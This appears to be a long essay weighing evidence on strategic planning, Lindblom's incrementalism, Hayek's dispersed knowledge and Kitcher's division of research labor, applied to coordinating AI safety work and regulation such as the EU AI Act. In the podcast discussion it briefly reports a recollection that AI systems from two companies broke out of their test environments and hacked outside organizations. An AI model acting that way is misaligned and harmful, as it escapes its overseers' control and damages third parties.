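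George and colleagues conclude that Mintzberg's criticisms lack empirical support, but this goes too far. They searched for articles that mention "strategic planning" and correlated the amount of planning with results. They therefore compared more planning with less, rather than comparing planning with a serious effort to learn from experiments. An organization that scores low on planning might be learning skilfully as it goes, or it might be badly run.

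In the largest and latest of these meta-analyses, *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2022) analyzed 183 independent samples, 84 of which no earlier meta-analysis had examined, and corrected for measurement error. They too found a positive correlation between planning and performance, and it had been stable over the decades. Large firms benefited more than small ones, and manufacturers more than other firms. They warn that these differences depend partly on how researchers measured planning and performance.

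Planning seems to help small groups as well. *Planning and performance in teams*, a meta-analysis of 1,885 teams, found a correlation of 0.31 between planning and performance, though most of the underlying studies were too small to detect an effect reliably.

### Reasons to distrust the correlation

Planning could as easily be a result of high profits as a cause of them, because planning departments cost money and a firm in trouble may cut them early. In five of the studies that Armstrong reviewed, the financial results came from years before the researchers had sorted the firms into planners and non-planners. When he excluded the studies most open to this objection, planners still did better in six of the remaining seven comparisons and tied in the other. This partly addresses the question of which came first, but good management could still be the cause of both.

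Managers also often rate their own results. Of the 31 studies that George and colleagues pooled, 24 took their measures of planning and performance from a single source, typically one survey. A manager who is proud of the company is likely to rate both its planning and its performance highly, which creates a correlation even if the two are unrelated. Studies that used more than one source found effects about 0.16 lower, a big drop when the average is 0.23. Journals may also prefer positive results. George and colleagues ran two statistical tests for this, and only one detected a problem.

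It is also unclear what counts as planning. *The Real Value of Strategic Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a manager who likened the company's process to life under communism, "We pretend to make strategy and they pretend to follow it." If a survey asked whether the company had a formal plan, it would presumably answer yes, even though the manager described the process as a pretence.

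In a reply to Boyd, Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994) showed how much this matters. Their interviewers had asked 113 large American manufacturers whether they regularly developed a formal corporate plan. The 70 that said yes and the 43 that said no earned about the same return on capital. The researchers then used answers to more than 500 questions to sort the firms by what they actually did. They called plans "strategic" if they dealt with where to put resources over the long run, and "financial" if they mostly projected trends and set budgets.

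| What the firm did | Firms | Average yearly return on capital, 1977–1981 | Still independent in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plans in the divisions, combined into a corporate plan | 24 | 12.0% | 67% |
| Strategic plans in the divisions only | 37 | 11.2% | 70% |
| Financial plans at corporate level | 34 | 10.5% | 39% |
| Financial plans in the divisions only | 11 | 9.2% | 55% |
| No long-term planning | 7 | 13.2% | 29% |

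Capon and colleagues say that strategic planning appears to double a firm's chance of surviving. Pooling the rows gives survival rates of about 69 percent for strategic planners and 41 percent for all other firms, a large difference but not quite double. "Surviving" here means remaining independent, so a firm whose owners sold it at an excellent price counts as not having survived.

The bottom row shows how results can be biased when failed firms drop out of the data. The seven non-planners had the highest average return at the start, mostly because of one very profitable firm, but only two were still independent in 1991. A researcher who began that year could have surveyed only those two, and might have concluded that firms can safely do without plans. The same bias can make planning look better than it is, because a survey also misses firms that followed a careful plan into bankruptcy.

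The top two rows are the most relevant to choosing between one plan and many. Firms whose divisions planned strategically survived about equally often whether or not head office combined the plans. Firms that combined them had steadier and slightly higher returns. In this sample, survival was more closely related to whether people thought about the long run than to whether head office combined their plans.

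### Planning in unstable environments

If Mintzberg is right, planning should do worst where change is fast, because forecasts fail there. Many experts agreed. At a conference of strategy scholars and practitioners in London in 1981, Armstrong asked when formal planning was most useful. Of the fourteen people who mentioned change in the environment, eleven thought planning was less suitable when change was rapid.

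Most of the studies suggest that planning helps more when conditions are changing or uncertain. In Armstrong's review, formal planning did better in all five comparisons that involved large changes, but in only five of the other ten. One pair of researchers found that planners clearly outperformed non-planners among makers of drugs, chemicals and machinery, where new products came quickly, but not in food, oil and steel. Hamann and colleagues, with far more data, also found that planning had larger effects in organizations that faced high uncertainty.

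In 1999, Peter Brews and Michelle Hunt tested the dispute between Ansoff and Mintzberg with a survey of 656 firms. They measured both formal planning and incrementalism, which means making small changes and then correcting them. Good strategy-making included both, especially in unstable environments. Instability did not reduce the need for formal planning. Firms in unstable environments were better at planning and altered their plans more readily.

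They also found no link between planning and outside measures of performance until a firm had been planning for at least four years. Perhaps planning takes that long to learn. Or firms that get nothing from it may give up within four years, leaving only the satisfied ones in the sample.

*Strategic Planning in Unstable Environments* (Brews and Purohit, 2007), a later survey of 886 firms, found that firms plan more as their environment becomes less stable. The increase was greatest in the kinds of planning that encourage new ideas and adjust through discussion. Managers could all be making the same mistake under pressure, so this doesn't show that planning helps, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that turbulence makes planning impossible. In *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, a study of large oil companies, Grant (2003) complained that both sides of the debate had argued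 from caricatures of planning, with little evidence of how companies actually planned.

Andersen (2004), in *Integrating Decentralized Strategy Making and Strategic Planning Processes in Dynamic Environments*, studied 185 manufacturing organizations in industries from food processing to computers. In the fast-changing industries, organizations that planned performed better, and so did those that let people below the top make strategic decisions. Andersen concluded that the two practices complement each other. At the pump company, this would mean the directors keep their three-year plan and the engineer can build her small pump without asking them.

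So Mintzberg's prediction fails in its simple form. But the planning that does well in unstable environments is flexible and leaves room for other people's initiative, which makes it very different from Ansoff's 1965 procedure. Mintzberg could reply that this isn't planning by his definition, but if every successful plan counts as learning, no survey could prove him wrong. A better reply would be that "unstable" in these studies usually means an industry with many new products or changeable markets, where firms constantly get new information and can revise their plans. The surveys are much weaker evidence about a single abrupt change that nobody has experienced before.

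### How far this applies to AI safety

The results apply best to individual AI safety organizations. A nonprofit that tests AI models, or a government institute, is a single organization with a budget and a director. George and colleagues found that planning helps public bodies about as much as firms, so it probably helps these organizations at least somewhat.

Evidence about planning within organizations may not apply to a plan for the whole field. George and colleagues found no studies of planning in systems made up of several organizations, and named this as a gap. Even the firms in Capon and colleagues' table whose divisions planned separately had one owner and one head office that could close a division that caused trouble, whereas nobody can close a rival AI company.

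The studies give some reason to expect that a plan for the field would work less well than a plan for a firm. Formal planning did better in all four of Armstrong's comparisons where the planners were known to have tried to win people's commitment. Such commitment would be hard to get in AI safety, because people in the field disagree about what the problem is. Many parties would also have to help draw up a joint plan, since none of them can give orders to the rest. George and colleagues found that planning that emphasizes wide participation had a significantly weaker link with performance than formal planning did. Armstrong's evidence mildly favoured participation, so the question is not settled, and neither study looked at participants who compete with one another.

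It is also unclear what a researcher would measure in AI safety. A researcher can compare companies by their yearly earnings, but AI safety organizations are trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, so they all have the same record on that outcome, whether or not they plan. A researcher could count papers, laws or safety tests instead, but organizations set these goals for themselves. Planning looks most effective when judged by such goals, though meeting them is the weakest evidence that it improves results.

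Finally, a correlation describes what tends to happen across many organizations. When one manufacturer plans badly and fails, its competitors take over its customers. An investor who owns shares in a hundred firms can accept a practice that helps on average but backfires in one case in ten. People who fear an irreversible accident with AI have to care much more about the cases where planning backfires, and these studies provide very little evidence about what goes wrong in them.

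## Policy made in small steps

A government often has to act while the people it answers to still disagree about its purpose, which a company's owners can settle. The AI safety field also has to act amid such disagreement. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued that officials manage this by changing existing policy a little at a time, and that for complicated problems this usually works better than trying to analyze everything first. Aguilar Villanueva (1992), in *La hechura de las políticas*, reprinted the article in Spanish with Lindblom's 1979 sequel and pieces by several of his critics.

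### Two methods

Lindblom called the textbook method the root method because the official starts again from first principles each time. She states her goals and ranks them, lists every policy that might serve them, uses theory to predict all the important consequences, and picks the policy that does best. The branch method, or *successive limited comparisons*, starts from the policy already in force. The official compares it with a few slightly different alternatives, chooses one, watches what happens, and repeats the process.

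Lindblom thought nobody could really follow the root method on a complicated problem. An official drafting a soil programme for farmers would have to predict how a change in farm incomes would affect migration to the cities, family ties, social security, taxes, export prices and relations with the Soviet Union. The branch method avoids most of this work because the official only has to study how the alternatives differ from current policy, which she already knows something about.

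Making policy in small steps also lets an official act without first deciding what matters most. In Lindblom's example, an official must rehouse tenants before their buildings are demolished. She wants to empty the buildings quickly, find people suitable homes, avoid trouble with residents elsewhere, and persuade people instead of forcing them. Suppose she has two schemes that do equally well, except that one empties the buildings two months sooner and the other forces out fifty fewer families. She only has to decide whether finishing two months sooner is worth forcing out fifty more families in this case. A general ranking of speed against consent wouldn't help her, since she would answer differently if the buildings were about to collapse.

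For the same reason, people with different goals can agree on a policy. Lindblom noted that American liberals supported larger old-age pensions because they wanted a stronger federal welfare system, while conservatives supported them to reduce union pressure for private pension plans. If each side had insisted on settling the purpose first, pensions might not have grown. *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching summary, describes the usual test of a good policy in Lindblom's branch method as whether analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree on what it is for. In AI policy, someone who fears losing control of AI and someone who fears fraud can both support a law that makes companies report serious incidents.

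Agreement is a weaker test of a policy than it sounds, because a group can agree on one that fails or that harms people outside the group. Lindblom had an answer to the second problem.

### Watchdogs and mutual adjustment

An official who studies only a few differences will overlook some consequences. Lindblom admitted this, but expected other people to catch what the official missed. He thought that where people are free to organize, nearly every interest has a *watchdog*, a group or agency that looks after it. The watchdog may prevent damage or get it reversed afterwards. Lindblom used the term *mutual adjustment* for the process in which such groups respond to one another without a central coordinator. They can do this without negotiating or even being in touch.

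Lindblom's example was the distribution of income in the United States. No part of the government oversees it as a whole, but farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and housing agencies all shape it. A problem that one neglects is often another's main concern. *Assessing incrementalism*, a 2011 review of the theory, connects this idea with Lindblom's training as an economist, since market prices also result from many separate decisions, with nobody planning the outcome. Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument about knowledge that no central planner can collect.

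In the 1979 sequel, Lindblom separated three ideas that readers had confused: policy that changes in small steps, analysis that covers only small changes, and mutual adjustment. A dictator could change policy in small steps without any mutual adjustment. Lindblom still held that nobody can analyze a complex problem completely, so analysts should choose carefully what to leave out. He also argued that small steps need not be slow, because a quick series of them can change more than a major reform that comes once in a generation.

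But by then he trusted the watchdogs less. He wrote that many groups have some influence on secondary questions, though very unequal amounts. On fundamental questions, he saw hardly any visible competition between groups, and business had disproportionate power. This is a serious concession if the theory is to guide AI policy, because the companies that governments might want to restrain are among the richest in the world, and some of the people who would suffer from the worst outcomes haven't been born yet.

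### Where small steps fail

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli policy scholar, replied to Lindblom in 1964. He thought small steps made sense only if present policy works tolerably well and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it is changing much. A newly independent country that wanted rapid development could not start from its colonial rulers' policies. American officials in the 1930s faced problems so new that they had little past policy to adjust. Armed forces that improve their methods gradually end up with methods suited to the previous war.

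Dror also thought agreement was dangerous in new conditions, because people who don't understand a situation can easily agree on a catastrophic policy. He worried that the article would give officials, most of whom already avoided looking for alternatives, a scientific excuse for not looking.

AI fails to meet at least the second and third of Dror's conditions. Lindblom's defenders can reply that the root method also fails when a problem has no precedent. If so, neither method is safe, as in the dispute between Mintzberg and Ansoff.

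A better reply comes from a definition that Lindblom and Robert Dahl published in 1953, which *Assessing incrementalism* quotes. They counted even a large change as incremental if people know roughly as much about its consequences as about those of the existing situation. Nobody knows very well what will happen if companies keep building more powerful AI. By this definition, a strict limit on AI development might count as a small step, even if it looked large to the companies.

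In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise he called *mixed scanning*. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky in little detail and one that examines whatever looks worth a closer view. Officials would occasionally review the overall direction of policy and make a fundamental decision, then proceed in small steps until the next review. The result resembles an umbrella strategy whose boundaries leaders reconsider from time to time. Lindblom could accept most of this, provided nobody claimed that the broad review covered everything. *Assessing incrementalism* concludes that if incrementalism always includes some broad analysis, it differs little from its rival.

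Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner raised an objection in 1979 that is harder to accommodate. People can learn from a small step only if it has an effect they can see, roughly in proportion to its size. Some effects have thresholds. A lake may absorb fertilizer for years with little visible change and then fill with algae in one summer. Until then, officials who checked it each year would have seen little reason to stop. Thresholds can also hide benefits. A vaccination campaign that reaches a tenth of the population may barely slow an epidemic, and officials who judged by that result would cancel a programme that would have worked at full size. To avoid either mistake, they need some theory of lakes or epidemics, but the branch method was supposed to work without one.

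Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, set out four conditions that make small steps less useful for coping with uncertainty, and argued that these conditions follow from Lindblom's own logic. He used them to explain why relatively centralized and planned organizations develop in some complex environments. Some kinds of complexity therefore favour planning, so the complexity of AI is not enough to show that it can't be planned for.

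Lindblom also assumed that officials could usually reverse a mistaken step. Later research on *path dependency*, the way early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, has weakened that assumption. If a city approves one road at a time, it can become a place where hardly anyone can live without a car after thirty years, even though no single decision was large.

### Long stability and sudden jumps

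Lindblom was describing how policy is made as well as advising how to make it. He wrote that in democracies "policy does not move in leaps and bounds". More than half a century later, after two American politicians had negotiated a modest budget compromise, Samuelson quoted the line with approval in *Budget deal ignores real issue*.

Two political scientists, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, tested this claim against government budgets. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) write the pure form of incrementalism as an equation:

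P<sub>t</sub> = P<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

Here P<sub>t</sub> is this year's policy, P<sub>t−1</sub> is last year's, and e<sub>t</sub> is an adjustment that an outsider can treat as random. If each adjustment is the sum of many small influences, the changes over many years should follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, a change more than four standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 16,000 cases.

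Most yearly changes in real budgets are smaller than a bell curve would predict, and a few are enormous. Jones and Baumgartner argue that this happens because officials ignore the signs of a problem for years, then overreact when they finally notice it. In this theory, called *punctuated equilibrium*, Lindblom's small steps are a special case. Robinson, in an encyclopedia entry, traces the theory's roots to Lindblom's work.

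The finding counts against Lindblom's description of how policy is made more than against his advice, since a jump in spending may well be a mistake. But anyone who recommends small steps on AI should expect a jump eventually, probably after an accident. *Assessing incrementalism* points out that politicians who know little about a problem but want to look decisive have no particular reason to prefer small steps. They will probably use whatever proposals are available, which is a good reason to draft some larger measures carefully in advance.

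### Four questions for two AI risks

The objections suggest four questions to ask before relying on small steps. The table applies them to two risks from AI.

| Question | Chatbots that harm vulnerable users | AI that automates AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Is feedback quick? | Often within months | Possibly too late to use |
| Can people reverse errors? | They can change the product, but not undo a death | Possibly not |
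| Do effects grow smoothly? | Roughly with the number of users | Possibly not, if research suddenly speeds up |
| Can the people affected object? | Yes, in court and in the press | Most of them can't see the work |

In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT (*Raine v. OpenAI*). The company introduced parental controls the following month. The controls may not be good enough, but parents, courts and legislators can see how they work and demand better ones. This is mutual adjustment much as Lindblom described it. It also shows a drawback of the method, since the watchdogs in this case acted after a death.

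The second risk is that AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which could make progress much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that this had already started. AI was writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, he said, but neither company had fully automated its research. Nobody knows how much full automation would speed up research. A gradual speedup would leave time for warnings, but in an abrupt one the last safe step may look just like the ones before it. The "possibly" entries in the table are therefore a reason not to rely on trial and error to prevent a disaster, though they don't mean that one is expected.

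### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is an ambitious attempt to govern AI by plan, and lawmakers have had to adjust it from the start. The draft that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring, and put duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It left most other uses alone. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later.

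The European Parliament and the national governments had to work out rules for these models during the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding ones, and the negotiators reached a deal only in December 2023. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Lindblom would have expected a comprehensive plan to miss something this important. The lawmakers could add the missing rules fairly easily because they had moved slowly and not yet passed the law.

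The Act takes effect in phases. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the duties on makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, although models already on the market got two more years. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices in August 2027. But the bodies writing the technical standards that companies needed for compliance fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, part of its Digital Omnibus package, that would postpone these two start dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

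In late 2026 the Act is still only partly in force. The bans apply, and so do the duties on makers of new general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine those makers since August 2.

A phased law looks like Lindblom's method, but the proposed postponement was closer to mutual adjustment than to a lesson from experience, because no company had yet had to carry out the high-risk duties. The standards were late, companies and some governments complained, the Commission responded, and digital rights groups then objected to the response. The University of Utah advises people applying Lindblom's ideas to build measures of success and review dates into a programme. The Act has review dates, but a review can't show much about duties that haven't started.

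The Act's threshold for the most powerful models is one of its easier parts to correct. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that number without a new law, and can add other models to the category. Even so, critics of early regulation dislike such thresholds, because they expect computing power to become a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

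### Ball's case for waiting and Kokotajlo's challenge

One of these critics is Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. Ball does think AI is important, and put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. His argument, like Séb Krier's defence of trial and error, rests on how little anyone knows in advance.

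Ball said nobody could yet tell whether AI companies would end up like utilities or like Standard Oil, the oil monopoly. He warned that "regulation invites path dependency". For example, a government's rules to prevent rogue AI might make it hard to release open-source models. If the real danger turns out to be a few companies with too much power, those rules will have made it worse and may be difficult to remove.

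Ball supports some early action. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but in 2025, after new "reasoning" models had impressed him, he supported its successor, SB 53. He favours acting early against well-defined threats, such as future quantum computers that could break today's encryption. He also supports transparency rules and whistleblower protection because they would help in almost any future. He would combine several imperfect defences against bioweapons. If DNA suppliers had to screen every order above 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, a criminal could order pieces of 49 and join them, so Ball would add disease surveillance to back up the screening.

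This position is more careful than simply waiting, but Ball's argument about path dependency also applies to inaction. He worries about an AI company worth $50 trillion. Such a company would keep growing while a government waited to learn more, and it would be at least as hard to undo as a bad regulation.

Kokotajlo wants people who expect to muddle through to describe how that would go. On the Lawfare podcast he described *scenario scrutiny*, writing out in detail what would happen if people followed a plan or had none. He suggested that muddling through might look like *AI 2027*, his group's earlier forecast, which ends badly. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's recommended path, Congress passes an AI transparency law and other modest reforms in 2027. Kokotajlo thinks these would be good but would leave the race between companies much as it was.

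His demand is partly unfair. People who intend to respond to events can't list all their responses in advance, and one scenario with a bad ending doesn't show that the ending is likely. But they can reasonably say who would notice trouble, how soon, and what those people could still do about it.

Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast, recalled that in July 2026 AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organizations. Kokotajlo said that, after his group published its plan, 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking that the government have the power to slow AI development, and that both companies had more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging. People inside the companies were willing to object, and their employers listened, although a petition doesn't slow AI development by itself.

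Kokotajlo also moved a little towards the incrementalists. In *AI 2040*, almost nothing important happens until the United States makes a deal with China. He said he now possibly regretted that choice, because serious domestic rules would be easier to get than the deal, and getting them first would make the deal more likely.

Kokotajlo and Ball disagree mostly about how much time there is. Ball expects it will take decades to build the infrastructure and replace the equipment that AI needs to act in the physical world, which would give governments many chances to notice and correct mistakes. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before 2030. Several of the worst answers in the table become much less worrying if Ball is right about the pace. But if Kokotajlo is right, a government that waits for the public to object may have very little time to react.

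## Dispersed knowledge and the case against a central planner

Lindblom doubted that officials could fully analyze even one complicated policy. Economists had been arguing since 1920 about a much larger version of the problem, whether a single office could direct a whole economy. Many of the reasons people give for distrusting a central planner, including in AI safety, come from this socialist calculation debate.

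### Planning without prices

The case against a central planner began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), who asked in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* how a state that owned every factory and mine would decide how to use them. He expected consumers in such a state to go on trading. If officials handed out tobacco coupons, smokers would soon settle on a rate, say five cigarettes for a cigar, and officials could learn what people wanted from that rate. But nobody would buy or sell mines and turbines, so they would have no prices.

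Suppose the state has to choose between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine. Each project needs a different mixture of steel, land, labour and time. In a market economy, a manager can add up the costs in money and compare them with what the electricity or the coal would earn. Mises thought that officials without market prices would have no reliable way to compare the projects, since they can't add tons of steel to hours of work. He admitted that calculating in money leaves some things out, such as the beauty of a waterfall that a waterworks would spoil.

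The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in 1936 and 1937. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes his proposal, in which the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. The board could start with arbitrary prices. It would raise the price of steel if factories wanted more than the steelworks produced, and lower the price if steel piled up. Managers would have to accept these prices, keep their costs down, and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. After enough corrections, supply should roughly match demand. Lange thought socialists should put a statue of Mises in the hall of the planning board in gratitude for his raising the problem.

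### Hayek and the price of tin

Friedrich Hayek (1945) pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that everyone plans, and that the real dispute is whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan for themselves. He preferred whichever arrangement made fuller use of what people know. Much of that is *dispersed knowledge*, which is knowledge of local circumstances that many people hold and no one person has in full. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts soon go out of date, and they are lost in statistics because a statistician has to group together things that differ in quality and location.

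Hayek uses the tin market to show how people use this knowledge. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a tin mine closes. The price rises, and manufacturers on the other side of the world use less tin or switch to something else. The substitute becomes scarcer, so its price rises too, and its users start to economize. Hardly any of these people know what caused the shortage, but the price is enough for them to act on. Lange's board could also raise the price of tin, but only after the shortage had appeared in its reports.

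Hayek conceded that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of *scientific* knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. AI safety research is largely science, so his argument seems weaker against a central panel for it than against a central planner for tin. But researchers also have dispersed knowledge. One of them may know that a published method stops working on larger models, or that a nearby team has computing time it isn't going to use.

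### What a faster computer can't solve

It is easy to confuse the claim that planners can't compute enough with the claim that some knowledge does not exist until people act.

Lange thought the computing problem was temporary. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that he would now simply put the equations for a whole economy on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old-fashioned computing device, though he admitted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko was less hopeful. According to a foreword to Mises's essay, he joked that even computers would need 30,000 years to finish a proper plan for a single year. Still, if computing were the only obstacle to central planning, it would shrink as computers improved.

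*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, makes the other claim, that people compete because that is how they find out things they would otherwise never learn. Hayek compared economic competition to a sporting event, which would be absurd to hold if everyone knew the winner in advance. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) also distinguishes between using knowledge scattered through society and creating new knowledge through innovation. Even with unlimited computing power, the pump company's directors could not have found the greenhouse business in their records of past orders.

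Lange had similarly written that the television industry creates the demand for televisions, and not the other way round, so today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment. He took this as a reason for planners to decide on such investment, whereas Hayek took it as a reason to let many people try things. Neither conclusion follows automatically, because a planner can order experiments too. But somebody at the centre has to approve those experiments, which makes it difficult to try ideas that nobody there believes in.

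Hayek also admitted that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases where it is useful, because nobody knows what there was to discover. He could only compare societies that relied on competition with those that didn't, and we can't make a similar comparison for AI safety because there is no second field.

### Coordination without prices

AI safety researchers do face some prices, such as those of computing power and skilled labour, but these mostly reflect what companies will pay to build and sell AI. The outcome that matters most, avoiding catastrophe, has no market price, so no price rises when researchers neglect an important question. If the field is to coordinate without a central plan, researchers need some other signal of where work is most needed.

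Science is the obvious precedent. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) compared it to several people trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces equally among them would be useless, because few of one person's pieces would fit together. Giving everyone a complete copy would be only slightly better. The best method is to have them work on one puzzle together, where they can see each piece someone fits and look for the next step. Scientists do this by reading one another's published results. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment, as Lindblom did, and considered the market a special case in which people respond to prices instead of publications.

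He thought an authority trying to direct all this from the centre would bring science almost to a standstill. His main evidence was an episode from 1945, when the physicist Sir Charles Darwin asked the Royal Society to help identify neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. Committees drew up lists, which Darwin found rather disappointing, and a year later the Society sent its recommendations to the universities, where they had hardly any effect. The chemistry committee wanted a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry there.

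This shows only that some committees with little power wrote vague lists. Polanyi concluded from it that no central authority could improve on what scientists do spontaneously. Another of his examples is evidence against that view. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio about practical uses for the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Einstein couldn't have planned for the bomb, but it came out of the Manhattan Project, an enormous government programme with a single purpose.

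Polanyi allowed for emergencies in which scientists would willingly work on tasks of public interest, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years think we are in one now. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) takes seriously Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science but would moderate his main conclusions, which seems right.

AI safety also differs from a jigsaw. Solving a jigsaw together depends on everyone seeing the table, but AI companies keep some of their results secret, and researchers may withhold a finding that could help somebody build a more dangerous system. It is also much harder to tell whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones than to see whether two jigsaw pieces fit.

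### Grants, citations, hiring and criticism

Publication alone doesn't determine who gets funded or hired. Polanyi thought scientists could decide this because each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and their overlapping judgments form a common scientific opinion. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* similarly describes grants, prizes and prestige as feedback that spreads scientists across different approaches without an explicit plan. AI safety researchers get such feedback mainly from grants, citations, hiring and public criticism.

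A grant shows that somebody with money found a proposal promising, but two or three people may decide on a grant, whereas thousands of buyers help set the price of tin. Polanyi thought the number of funders didn't matter as long as they all followed scientific opinion. In AI safety that opinion is divided, so it matters a lot whose opinion the funders follow. Applicants also learn what funders like and describe their work accordingly, which can make funders think the field agrees with them.

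Citations are better evidence that other researchers found a result useful. But they come late, and they favour work that is easy to extend or that helps companies improve their products. If nobody writes up a failed method, it gets no citations, and another team may try it again.

Hiring draws on unwritten knowledge, since colleagues usually know who is good. Polanyi wanted universities to appoint the ablest person they could get, whatever the specialty, and praised Manchester for choosing four physicists in a row who worked on different things. This is sensible if employers want what science needs. But AI companies have their own problems to solve and can pay much more than nonprofits, so an area of safety research may be crowded just because its jobs pay well.

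Public criticism can catch mistakes that funders and employers miss or prefer not to mention. But critics can judge only what they can see, so a company that publishes its safety failures gives them more to attack than one that hides them. Some critics are also competitors, including at least one signer of *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

Critics can also be wrong together. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, recalls that most geologists in the 1920s and 1930s rejected continental drift because the physics seemed to rule it out. Only a few, such as Alexander du Toit, continued to work on it. Physicists similarly ignored experiments, published by Lord Rayleigh in 1947, that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving off far too much energy. They could find no fault in the experiments, but as far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring them. Few people at the time could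 have said which of these two ideas deserved more attention.

All of this feedback is worse than prices at correcting shortages. When tin is scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to supply more. A neglected research question has few papers to cite, few experts to hire and few applicants for grants, so it can easily stay neglected.

### Dividing researchers between two approaches

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, wanted to know how a community should divide itself between a promising approach and a less promising one. His reasoning is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose 20 researchers can work on approach A or approach B, and that with *n* people working on it, each approach has this chance of success:

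P<sub>A</sub>(n) = 0.6(1 − e<sup>−n/5</sup>)

P<sub>B</sub>(n) = 0.3(1 − e<sup>−n/5</sup>)

The part in brackets rises from zero towards one, quickly at first and then more slowly, so the first few people make the most difference. A's chance of success stays below 60 percent and B's below 30 percent, however many people join. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P<sub>A</sub>)(1 − P<sub>B</sub>).

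| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 58.7% | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 65.2% |
| 13 | 7 | 55.5% | 22.6% | 65.6% |
| 12 | 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 64.4% |

Putting everyone on A gives about a 59 percent chance of success, and a 12–8 split gives about 65 percent. Kitcher's formula gives 12–8 for these numbers because he assumed, for simplicity, that the two approaches could not both succeed. If the approaches are independent, 13–7 is very slightly better. The exact split hardly matters, which helps anyone who has to choose one with poor information.

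Splitting the group also protects against ranking the approaches wrongly. If B is really the approach with the 60 percent ceiling, the group's chance of success is 29 percent with everybody on A and 62 percent with the 12–8 split. This protection depends on the approaches being different enough. If B could work only when A did, the split would lower the chance of success to about 55 percent. AI safety has many research directions, but some may rely on the same assumption about how future AI systems will be built.

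The researchers may not choose a good split without guidance. Working alone, each would have an 11 percent chance of success with A and a 5 percent chance with B, so if they all go by these odds, they all choose A. A researcher who can see the others' choices and wants to be on the team most likely to succeed will also choose A. Yet the twentieth person adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to A's chance of success, and moving that person to B would raise the group's chance by two points.

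Kitcher's solution relied on personal ambition. Suppose that each approach that works earns a prize, and that everyone working on it has an equal chance of getting the prize. With all 20 people on A, each has about a 3 percent chance of a prize, but the first person to move to B has a 5 percent chance. People keep moving until 15 are on A and 5 are on B, when nobody can gain by switching and the group does almost as well as it could. The prize works rather like a price, because an approach with few people on it offers each of them a better chance of winning.

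This fails if an approach needs a critical mass of people before it produces anything, because the first person to move gains very little. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve the problem by moving a whole group at once. In AI safety, a funder can do much the same by paying for a new team. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division of labor depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on something like an invisible hand.

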